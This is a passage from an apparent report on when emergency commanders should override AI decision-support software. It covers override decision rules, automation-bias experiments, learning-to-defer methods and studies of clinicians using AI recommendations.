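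Rare disasters fail the test. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports. Steel may weaken in a regular way, but no firefighter has had enough practice to learn the signs. The officers at the oil pumping station were in a similar position. Software fitted to past incidents also lacks enough examples, though a physics-based simulation may depend on them less. When there is no good reason to trust either the commander or the software, it makes sense to choose actions that crews can undo and to find somebody who has seen such a fire before.

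These conditions also limit how far Meehl's results apply to fires. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly beat people in two kinds of environment, those where the cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, and those so predictable that lapses of attention cause most of the errors. Most of the studies that followed Meehl's examined noisy environments with weak cues. A house fire probably lies between the two extremes, where a formula's advantage is much less certain.

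### A simple override rule

A service that knows how good its commanders are must still consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. The following rule is an illustration with invented figures, and no service uses it as a standard.

Suppose a commander objects to a recommendation, and let r be the chance that the commander is right. Following a wrong recommendation causes a loss L1, overriding a right one causes a loss L2, and the delay from any override adds a loss c.

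| Policy | If the commander is right (chance r) | If the software is right (chance 1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| Commander must follow the recommendation | L1 | 0 |
| Commander may override it | c | L2 + c |

The expected loss is r × L1 if the service binds the commander, and (1 − r) × L2 + c if it allows the override. Allowing it pays when the second amount is smaller:

(1 − r) × L2 + c < r × L1

Collecting the terms in r gives the rule:

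r > (L2 + c) / (L1 + L2)

In the ridge road example, the software recommends holding the road, and the commander wants to evacuate at once. If the software is wrong, following it will leave people in the village when the fire arrives, so L1 is set at 10. If it is right, overriding it will cause an unnecessary evacuation, and the fire may destroy a few houses that the crews could have saved, so L2 is set at 2. With a loss from delay of 0.4, the threshold is 2.4 / 12, or 0.20. The service should therefore allow the override even if commanders who make this objection are wrong almost four times in five.

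If the advice is reversed, the software recommends evacuating and the commander wants to keep everyone in place and hold the road. The loss from following a wrong recommendation is then only 2, while the loss from overriding a right one is 10. The threshold becomes 10.4 / 12, or 0.87, so commanders would have to be right in about seven of every eight such objections.

The same commander should therefore have wide freedom to override towards caution and very little to override towards danger. A single rule for all overrides would be too strict for the first kind or too loose for the second. It isn't always obvious which choice is the cautious one, though. If the only road out runs towards the fire, wrongly evacuating could kill more people than wrongly staying.

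Procedures affect the result by changing c. If a commander has to wait for a superior's agreement, and the wait raises c from 0.4 to 3, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.20 to 0.42. The same requirement may raise r by discouraging weak objections, so whether it helps depends on which effect is larger. Once the delay does as much harm as following the wrong recommendation would, no override is worth making.

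The rule assumes that either the software or the commander is right, but both plans could fail. It also requires somebody to decide how much villagers, houses and firefighters count relative to one another, which is a moral judgement that can't be calculated.

### Why average accuracy doesn't settle it

An override policy matters only when a commander objects to the software's recommendation, and the software may be much less accurate in those cases than on average. So even if a vendor can show that its software is right 95 per cent of the time, that is not enough to show that commanders should follow it when they object.

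In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 950 are right. Commanders object to 40, and the software is wrong in 24 of those, so r is 24 / 40, or 0.60. With the losses from the first case, allowing the overrides avoids a loss of 240 but adds 32 from mistaken overrides and 16 from delay. With the losses from the second case, it avoids only 48 and adds 176. If the software were just as accurate but commanders had been right in only four of the 40 objections, r would be 0.10 and allowing the overrides would increase the total loss in both cases.

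A commander's own average can mislead in the same way. Someone who makes excellent decisions without help may agree with the software on all the easy decisions and be wrong most of the time when they disagree with it. Commanders who objected at random would be right 5 per cent of the time in this example, and real objections might be right less often. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

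Measuring r is difficult because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected plan. Angelova and colleagues could estimate it because many judges handled many similar cases, assigned almost at random. Commanders don't face fires under those conditions. Reviews of disasters select cases that ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate r either. In Denmark, *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* found that 13 of 18 potentially preventable deaths involved a dispatcher departing from protocol. That is worrying, but an audit of deaths leaves out departures that saved someone, and a dispatcher who forgets a question hasn't made a considered objection. To estimate r, a service would have to record every objection, including those the commander dropped, and have reviewers judge them without knowing how the incident ended.

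### Authority and effort

A service can't treat r as fixed, because r depends on how hard commanders work to understand an incident, and they may work less hard if their understanding won't affect the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses this problem with an economic model.

An employer gives the final decision either to a worker or to an AI. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability E. The worker finds a good option with probability e, which rises with effort, and effort is unpleasant. Because the worker and the employer want slightly different things, the worker's favourite option gives the employer only a fraction α of the best possible payoff. Whichever of the two lacks authority can still give advice, and the one in charge takes it if they have found nothing themselves. As a share of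 the best possible payoff, the employer can expect:

Worker in charge: e × α + (1 − e) × E

AI in charge: E + (1 − E) × e × α

If the worker's effort, e, were the same in both arrangements, the AI should always be in charge, since it picks the employer's preferred option whenever it finds that option. The only reason to put the worker in charge is that authority encourages effort, because a worker who has it gains more from understanding the situation. A worker without authority is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

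Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Let α be 0.9, let the AI's choice be worth half as much to the worker as the worker's own favourite, and let the cost of effort be half the square of e. If the AI succeeds half the time, e is 0.75 when the worker has authority and 0.50 when the AI does. The employer gets 0.80 with the worker in charge and about 0.73 with the AI in charge. If the AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time, e falls to 0.55 with authority and to 0.10 without it, so a worker without authority has almost stopped looking. The employer still does slightly better with the AI in charge, getting 0.909 rather than 0.900, so the AI should decide.

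For a fire service, this means that a trial in which commanders had to follow the software could underestimate how good their objections would be if they were free to act on them. It also means that better software can make commanders worse at checking it. Athey and colleagues find conditions in which an employer would prefer a less reliable AI, to keep people alert.

In the model's basic version, the AI either finds the best option or recommends nothing, but in the ridge case an optimiser with an old map recommends the wrong plan without any sign of trouble. Commanders also have reasons besides authority to pay attention, such as their crews' safety. The model gives a reason to expect less effort from people without authority, but only experiments can show how much less.

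A service could instead ration overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from the default a limited number of times. The caseworker should use an override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving it for later. Suppose the caseworker has one override for two incidents, and each incident has an even chance of being one where overriding would help. If overriding always gains 6.8 when it helps, saving the override for the second incident is worth 3.4 on average, so the caseworker should use it at the first incident where it would help. If overriding usually gains 2 when it helps but gains 50 one time in ten, the average is the same, but the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 at the first incident and save the override for the second.

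Emergencies probably resemble the second pattern, with many trivial disagreements and a few that matter enormously. Commanders therefore have reason to avoid weakening their credibility with small objections, but a formal quota is hard to justify on these grounds, because a commander who had used it up would have to follow even a plainly wrong recommendation. The model also comes from homelessness services, where scarce housing limits overrides in a way that has no close equivalent at a fire.

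### Software that decides when to hand over

Computer scientists have instead trained software to recognise when a person should decide, an approach they call learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two functions together, one that makes a prediction and another that chooses between the prediction and the expert. The ideal rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the software to be right on it. If the software is 80 per cent sure of its answer and commanders are right in 90 per cent of similar cases, the commander decides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes an earlier version that adds a fixed penalty for each handover, much like c in the override rule.

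One attraction is that the person and the software don't both work on every case. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) cites evidence of automation bias when an AI offers a second opinion, and notes that a person and an AI together rarely outperform the better of the two alone.

People also get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83 per cent of normal mammograms in the early morning and 72 per cent by late morning. Their system tracks an expert's recent record and takes over more cases when the expert's accuracy falls. In a test using the recorded answers of three real people labelling small pictures, it was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored such changes, although the smallest gain could have been chance. Their other tests used simulated experts. They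 also note that a system that rarely consults the expert can't detect when the expert has recovered.

For commanders, the method has a more basic weakness. The software estimates how often experts are right in cases that look the same to it. The broken bulldozer isn't in its data, so it treats this fire like any other on which it was confident and doesn't defer to the commander. It will therefore fail to defer in many of the cases where the argument for discretion is best. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) instead has the person, who may know things the AI can't observe, decide when to rely on it. Learning to defer also needs many past decisions with known answers, which few commanders could supply. Even for their own system, Mou and colleagues say that experts should remain able to override it.

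### Blame without power

Who can fairly be blamed when an arrangement fails is a separate question from whether it saves the most lives. The argument about blame rests only on the premise that it is unfair to blame people for an outcome they had no real chance to prevent. A real chance requires the authority to act, enough information to see a reason to act, and enough time to do it.

A commander might spend the two-minute veto window talking to a crew in trouble. If the software then sends the other engines to the road and the fire reaches the village, it would be unfair to blame the commander for failing to veto. The people who set the two-minute limit, or who knew that commanders would be busy and went ahead with it anyway, had a much better chance to prevent this.

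When commanders take the job, they accept a duty to explain what happened, and perhaps to resign if public confidence requires it. But they can have to answer for an event without being at fault for it, and accepting the job doesn't give them more time to decide. It is more plausible to blame a commander for something they did control, such as ignoring a known software fault before the incident.

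Blame is harder to assign when a commander has only partial power to override. A commander may be able to countermand the order but expect to be disciplined for it. The threat of a reprimand is a weak excuse for not overriding if the commander knew that people would die, but a better one if the evidence was unclear. If a superior refuses permission to override, the superior should bear most of the blame, provided the commander passed on what they knew.

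Fear of blame can discourage commanders from overriding recommendations, and it may affect judges too. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation Albright offers is that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes.

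A service can reasonably bind its commanders when r is too low, but it should then take responsibility for the results. The Forest Service workshop noted that "rules take pressure off individuals", which is a real benefit only if the service that makes the decision also takes the blame for it.

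## Laboratory experiments on how much to automate

If people check less when a machine makes more of the decisions, software that is usually right could leave a commander less able to notice when it is wrong. Since about 1990, researchers have tested this by giving people different amounts of automation, letting it work well for a while, and then making it fail. Most participants were students running simulated machinery, and none of the experiments described here put a fire commander in charge of an incident.

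### The lumberjack effect

The researchers expected that as the degree of automation rises, people would perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Three of them had helped produce the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

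Those experiments were hard to combine because they covered different tasks, including aviation and process control, and few reported effect sizes, the standardised differences that a meta-analysis normally averages. The researchers therefore used rankings, giving manual work a rank of 0 within each experiment and the automated versions higher ranks. One version counted as more automated than another if it did more of the work at the same stage, extended to a later stage, or both. They had no way to rank two versions when one did more at an early stage and the other did more at a later stage, but none of the experiments included that comparison.

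They then ranked how people performed with each version, treating two versions as tied if they didn't differ significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well this ranking agrees with the ranking by degree of automation. It equals the number of pairs in which the more automated version scored higher minus the number in which it scored lower, all divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. If an experiment has four versions and scores rise with automation except that the second version outscores the third, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means scores rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means they fell with every increase. Tau suited these data because it depends only on order and doesn't assume that the ranks are evenly spaced.

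| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the loss of situation awareness and the drop in performance after a breakdown are less certain. Situation awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither harm would have been statistically significant.

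Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If performance drops by 1 per cent with each increase in automation, tau is −1, the same as if it dropped far more each time. A fire service therefore can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how much worse its commanders would do when the software failed.

### A leak in a space capsule

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran one of the 18 experiments. They had 56 engineering students manage the air supply of a simulated space capsule. The system ran automatically until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a bad sensor. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair took. To find the cause, students could check tank levels, flow rates and past readings, but each appeared only when clicked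 and disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

After a training session, the researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14. The first group had no help. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault. This is information analysis, the stage to which most predictive tools belong. The third had an aid that also listed what to do, as prescriptive software would. The fourth had an aid that did both and then carried out the actions once the student confirmed. This resembles rung 4 on the ladder of discretion, where the software enters a plan for the commander to approve.

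The students worked through five 40-minute periods with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in the first and last periods, and the three aided groups used their aids in between. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed an extra one. The researchers had warned students that the aids were not perfect and that they should check the diagnoses.

When the aids were right, the students who had them diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while the manual group diagnosed 91 per cent correctly. Students whose aid carried out the response ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for the other aided groups. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so the fastest group apparently checked them less before accepting them.

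When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. In the manual group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. The wrong diagnosis misled 43 per cent of the students whose aid only diagnosed, 50 per cent of those whose aid also recommended actions, and 36 per cent of those whose aid carried them out. With 14 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. But software misled students even when it recommended nothing, so a forecast alone could badly mislead a commander.

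Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. The researchers suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in. After a second experiment, with 88 students, they concluded that people may follow wrong advice because they don't check it, because they dismiss the evidence against it, or because they look at that evidence and don't notice what it means. A rule that commanders must open the map before accepting a recommendation would help only with the failure to check.

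These results allow a rough estimate of how accurate an aid must be to be worth having. Suppose people with an aid are always right when it is right, and are right 24 times in 42 when it is wrong, as these students were. They will match the manual group's 91 per cent if the aid is right about 79 per cent of the time, and beat it if the aid is more accurate. This estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that people would trust a poor aid as much as a good one, which they probably wouldn't. Still, it shows why a service might reasonably adopt an aid that misleads nearly half its users when it fails.

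### Where the harm begins

For commanders, the most important claim in the 2014 meta-analysis is that harm is most likely when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions, roughly the step from predictive to prescriptive analytics. Six of the experiments compared versions on either side of that step. In these, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, so both the benefit and the harm seemed greater. The researchers' explanation was that choosing an action helps people keep track of the situation, a benefit they lose when the machine chooses for them. If that is right, a fire service could use maps and forecasts freely but should be much more careful with software that recommends tactics.

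The evidence for this boundary is weaker than −0.90 suggests. The researchers identified it after seeing the results, while looking for factors that might explain them. The figure also appears to average only two experiments, with taus of −0.82 and −1, because the other four did not report how people performed after a complete breakdown. Both experiments came from the same group in Berlin.

The space capsule experiment, one of the two, points to a later boundary. When the students returned to manual work in the final period, those whose aid had carried out the response were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, while those with the other two aids had improved. People who received recommendations but carried out the actions themselves therefore kept their skills. Even the group that lost some skill at controlling the system could still diagnose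 faults.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), another of the 18, reports a similar result. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which the computer could take over generating options, selecting one, or carrying it out. They recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. When it only selected the option, they had less work and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

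A breakdown is also a poor test of whether commanders will override bad advice, because they can see that the screen is blank but may not notice that a recommendation is wrong. Studies of wrong advice give more support for the boundary between analysis and action selection. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment with airline pilots dealing with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel that something about the aircraft didn't fit. The aid that recommended a response did more harm. In a study of command-and-control decisions, wrong advice also did the most harm when the aid named a single best choice.

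The capsule experiment found no such difference, so the evidence on wrong recommendations is mixed. There is some reason to be warier of recommendations than of forecasts, but the evidence on skills is a clearer reason to keep commanders involved in carrying out decisions. That reason applies to rungs 6 and 7 of the ladder, where the software sends the crews, and to rung 4 if one tap on "confirm" issues every order.

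Leaving people only a veto might be less harmful than it sounds. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same simulation, one aid acted unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users coped better after a failure than people whose aid only made recommendations, apparently because they spent the waiting time checking. But the two groups were under different time pressure, and Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret.

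### Expert crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning, who have long doubted that levels of automation help designers, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. Automation improved routine performance in one of those four, made no significant difference in two and made it worse in one. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss. However, these experiments were often tiny, with six participants in one and three for each version of the automation in another, so a failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists.

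*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes an experiment with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three used software that guided them through operating procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual work. During a routine test, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to isolate it. The same fault caused trouble again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down automatically.

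More automation had no clear effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the fault, and situation awareness rose, so the expected harm did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues answered with five objections, the most important being that the automation never failed. The software helped crews through the procedure for a failed valve. More of that help could easily improve performance without showing what happens when the help is wrong.

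In 2024 the exchange became a debate about what counts as an automation failure, with 15 commentaries in one journal. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argued from three aviation incidents that the usual definition was too narrow, because automation often works exactly as designed but acts on bad information from a faulty sensor. One critic who otherwise sided with Wickens and colleagues accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic failure. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, examined how the idea of automation failure reaches its limits as people define the system more broadly, and argued for allowing several definitions.

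The case for a wider definition is convincing. At the ridge road, the optimiser follows its own rules correctly when it uses a forty-minute-old map, but a village could still burn. A review of research on automated driving found only two studies that had tested failures of this general kind. The nuclear experiment didn't test the ridge road problem either, because when the valve stuck, the procedure software could not proceed and so didn't keep giving confident advice based on a false picture. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an expert would notice and reject a wrong recommendation.

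The objection about sample size is now weaker. An experiment with eight crews could detect only fairly large differences, but in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They estimated the larger analysis's statistical power at 94 per cent. Small effects could still exist, but a large one in these scenarios now seems unlikely.

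Their measure of situation awareness is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply, fairly, that the 2014 meta-analysis also used indirect measures and treated mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as lost awareness. The measurement matters because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate link between awareness and task performance.

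Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Without one, it can test only the part of the trade-off that concerns failures. They also noted that the crews reported feeling less involved and cooperating less easily with the software as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the crews may simply have been unused to it. That is possible, but the opinions of experienced operators are still a reason to look for problems that an experiment with eight crews and one type of fault might not reveal.

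Neither the laboratory results nor the simulated power plant study, which tested only one kind of fault, shows whether expert commanders would lose awareness or skill. The experiment with pilots should worry a fire service more than either, because trained professionals in a realistic simulator followed wrong recommendations against the evidence of their own senses.

### People deciding with AI advice

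Newer research often compares a person and an AI working together with each of them working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the person and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), where the team was based, combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise in creative work.

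People can still do better with AI advice than without it. In an invented example, a person working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 80 per cent, and the person with the AI's advice 76 per cent. The advice has helped the person, but the person's overrides have made the decisions less accurate than the AI's own. That is an argument against overrides only if the AI could do the job alone. An AI can't yet walk around a burning building, but it might be able to choose which ambulance to send.

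Combinations of people and AI did better when the people were more accurate than the AI. This supports giving commanders the most discretion over the decisions they make best, though the right amount can change as AI improves. The experiments predate the much stronger AI models of 2026, and on any task where AI has since overtaken people, overriding it may now do more harm than it did then.

How an AI presents its advice also matters. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made decisions before and after receiving advice from one of five AIs, and their average accuracy rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Four of the AIs were equally accurate, at 66 per cent, but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People advised by these four reached 67 to 78 per cent, and did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. The fifth AI was right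 only 55 per cent of the time, yet the people it advised also reached 78 per cent. With its advice, these people were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone, so the average result in the 2024 meta-analysis does not hold in every case.

Software that recommends an action, such as holding a ridge road, should state how likely the recommendation is to be right. That estimate will be too high if the software is using an old map and has no way to detect that.

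Another approach is to get the human judgement before showing the advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that tools meant to support a decision often automate it by accident, leaving the person as a passive supervisor. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a method that avoids this. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The paper reports that this method is more accurate than giving people AI advice. At a large fire, the commander could state a plan before seeing the software's recommendation, and ask a second officer only if the two differed. At a house fire, there may be no second officer or no time to ask one.

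Software could also adjust how much it does, taking over more work when people are busy and handing it back later. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of this adaptive automation in industrial work, found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. In an emergency, commanders would have to know at every moment which decisions were still theirs, and a handover in the middle of an evacuation could be worse than a heavy workload.

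### From the laboratory to the fireground

Few of these experiments resemble emergency command. The students in the capsule experiment had a known list of nine possible malfunctions and could normally find the correct diagnosis by opening a few readings. At a wildfire, nobody may have the information needed to tell whether a recommendation is right. Commanders are also responsible for lives and may face an inquiry afterwards, unlike the students. Those pressures might make them check recommendations more carefully or defer to them more readily.

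Experience could also teach commanders when to override automation. In most experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. Real software tends to fail under particular conditions, and a commander who has used a fire-spread model for several seasons may have learned that it does badly in narrow valleys or after the wind changes. Experiments with random failures would not measure this skill and so would underestimate the value of discretion.

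Experiments could also overstate how well people would detect failures at work, because many include several failures in one session, and people usually detect later ones better than the first. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. A commander might use good software for years before it gives a dangerous recommendation, and that could be the first failure the commander has seen. A service could reduce this risk cheaply by including wrong recommendations in its training exercises without telling commanders which ones they are.

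## Simulated emergencies with trained responders

Simulations with trained responders come closer to real command than experiments with students, because participants apply their experience to problems from their own work. However, most participants in simulations that test advice are clinicians, and no lives depend on their answers. The most useful of these studies compares a display that organises information with the same display plus a recommendation, both of which a service might buy.

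### Information and recommendations in trauma care

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 34 doctors and a nurse practitioner from six American hospital systems. Each worked alone online through 12 cases of badly injured children. The researchers based the cases on real patients and picked ones that a statistical model had rated borderline. For each child, the clinician had to decide whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to operate on the brain.

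Each case began with a recorded ambulance report, followed by the findings of the hospital examination. The recording lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinician had 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering. Three cases came with no support. In three others, a display listed the findings as they came up in the recording and highlighted abnormal or worsening signs. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation about each treatment when the recording ended. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made nine of the 12 correct. They told the clinicians only that the system could make mistakes.

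One clinician had trouble playing two of the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people and 816 decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

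With an odds ratio of 1.80, a clinician who would otherwise be right half the time is right about 64 per cent of the time. The benefit of information alone is much less certain, because its interval runs from moderate harm to an odds ratio above 1.80.

The difference between the two displays could have been chance, so the study doesn't show that recommendations work better than information alone. Each clinician also saw the information-only display in just three cases, which made the study less likely to detect a benefit from it. A fire service choosing between a map and a map with advice can't rule out the plain map on this evidence.

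### How late advice could have helped

The recommendation often arrived too late. About half the time, clinicians gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before they knew the examination findings. They changed only 11 per cent of their answers afterwards. The software produced a correct recommendation for 306 decisions, but for 103 of them it appeared only after the clinician had answered and moved on to the next case.

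That leaves 203 decisions where the clinician could have drawn on correct advice. In 88 of these, the clinician had already chosen the right answer and kept it, and in 51 the clinician kept a wrong one. In another 29, the clinician first answered after seeing the recommendation and got it right. Fifteen answers changed from wrong to right. According to the paper, another 15 changed from right to wrong, so on these figures the changes produced no net gain in correct answers.

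The second 15 may be a mistake. The paper reports 69 wrong answers after a correct recommendation, but its categories add up to only 66. It also doesn't report how many clinicians first answered after the recommendation and were wrong. If the 15 belongs to that group, and only three answers switched from right to wrong, the advice looks more useful.

Neither version explains the whole benefit. Clinicians were at least eight percentage points more accurate with recommendations than with no support, or about 33 extra correct decisions out of 408. Some clinicians gave their first answer only after the recommendation. If they would otherwise have been right 55 per cent of the time, about the same as clinicians with no support, then these late answers and the changes of mind, including those after wrong advice, would account for roughly ten of the 33 on the paper's figures, or 15 if the second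 15 is a mistake.

Something else must account for the rest of the improvement. The display may have helped clinicians follow the case before any recommendation appeared, although it had no clear effect on its own. Clinicians may also have thought harder when they expected the software to disagree with them, or chance may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct and incorrect recommendations, which would be odd if following the advice caused the improvement. The study is good evidence that the system as a whole helped, though it only weakly supports the view that the advice was the reason.

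### Freedom to ignore the software

Eighteen of the clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. Several of those who had considered them said that a conflict with their own answer made them stop and think. One surgeon objected that many of these decisions depend on values, not data. A commander faces the same problem when an optimiser counts only houses.

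Some of the clinicians doubted that they could ignore such advice at work. They feared that choosing a different plan would make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. Doctors interviewed during the display's design had a similar worry, especially about systems that would store the recommendation in the patient's record.

Junior staff may find it even harder to ignore the advice. One surgical resident, a doctor still in training, expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming that the AI's training reflected the best standard. Another resident thought they could ignore it, though with difficulty, because doctors already disagree with test results. Both were predicting their own behaviour, and the experiment didn't test whether juniors deferred more. If they do, a service's newest officers will rarely override the advice, even if they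 have the same right to do so as everyone else.

Clinicians worried less about the display of information, which one expected to be "pretty objective", but the display could still mislead them. It showed whether each finding was normal and left out any that the team had not yet collected, so a short list of problems might mean a healthy patient or an unfinished examination. A fire map has the same weakness if it doesn't distinguish ground that isn't burning from ground that no aircraft has checked.

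Of the 19 doctors the researchers surveyed before building the display, 17 wanted it to show the recommended treatment, but only three wanted information about how well the software performed. Without that information, a doctor has little basis for deciding when to override the software.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Advice that software gives early is more likely to be wrong because it is based on less information. Waiting may make the advice more accurate, but the person may have already decided by then. People also treat advice differently depending on whether it comes before or after they decide.

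In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens using sets of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some people saw its recommendation, with a short explanation, at the same time as the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the second of two experiments, some of the 316 participants also had a timer with a suggested limit of one minute per puzzle.

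| Timer | When the advice appeared | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Share of flawed advice that people followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | With the puzzle | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| No | After a first answer | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Yes | With the puzzle | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Yes | After a first answer | 55 | 76% | 44% |

The order made no significant difference without the timer, but with it, people who saw the advice first finished each puzzle 14 seconds faster and followed bad advice more often. Their accuracy was barely lower, presumably because people who rely on an AI also follow its good advice. But every wrong prescription counted the same in this game. If the AI's mistakes had been much more harmful than its successes were helpful, as they could be when the software recommends holding the ridge road, saving 14 seconds might not have been worth it.

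A likely explanation is anchoring, in which people start from an initial answer and don't move far enough from it. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two other experiments with non-experts that fit this. In one, people saw an AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. Time pressure therefore seems to make people stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the software's or their own.

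Habits formed under time pressure can also persist. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people alternated between periods with and without the timer, and those who had worked against it behaved in much the same way once it was gone. Commanders who learn to use a tool at fast-moving house fires might similarly accept its advice too quickly at a flood that gives them hours to think.

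The people who followed flawed advice most often in the first ten minutes of the second experiment also tended to do so in the last ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, they were right 55 per cent of the time when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. The others were about equally accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. The researchers found this pattern while exploring the data, so it needs another test. If it holds for commanders, a service could use training exercises to identify which ones should commit to a plan before seeing the software's advice.

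Studies give mixed results about whether AI advice should come before or after professionals make their own judgment. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who score sleep recordings improved most in accuracy when the AI was used as a later check, but many of them preferred to have it from the start. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI for medical diagnosis, clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher with AI as a first opinion than with conventional resources, and 6.8 points higher with AI as a second opinion. The difference between the two orders could have been due to chance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists relied significantly more on AI when they were short of time, although its help also seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure on their accuracy.

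When a service sets up the screen, it has to choose whether to show advice first or second, and that choice could affect how often commanders follow bad advice even if the override rules stay the same. These results don't justify always showing advice second, though the case for doing so is strongest where people are hurried and the software's mistakes are serious.

### Problems that nobody notices

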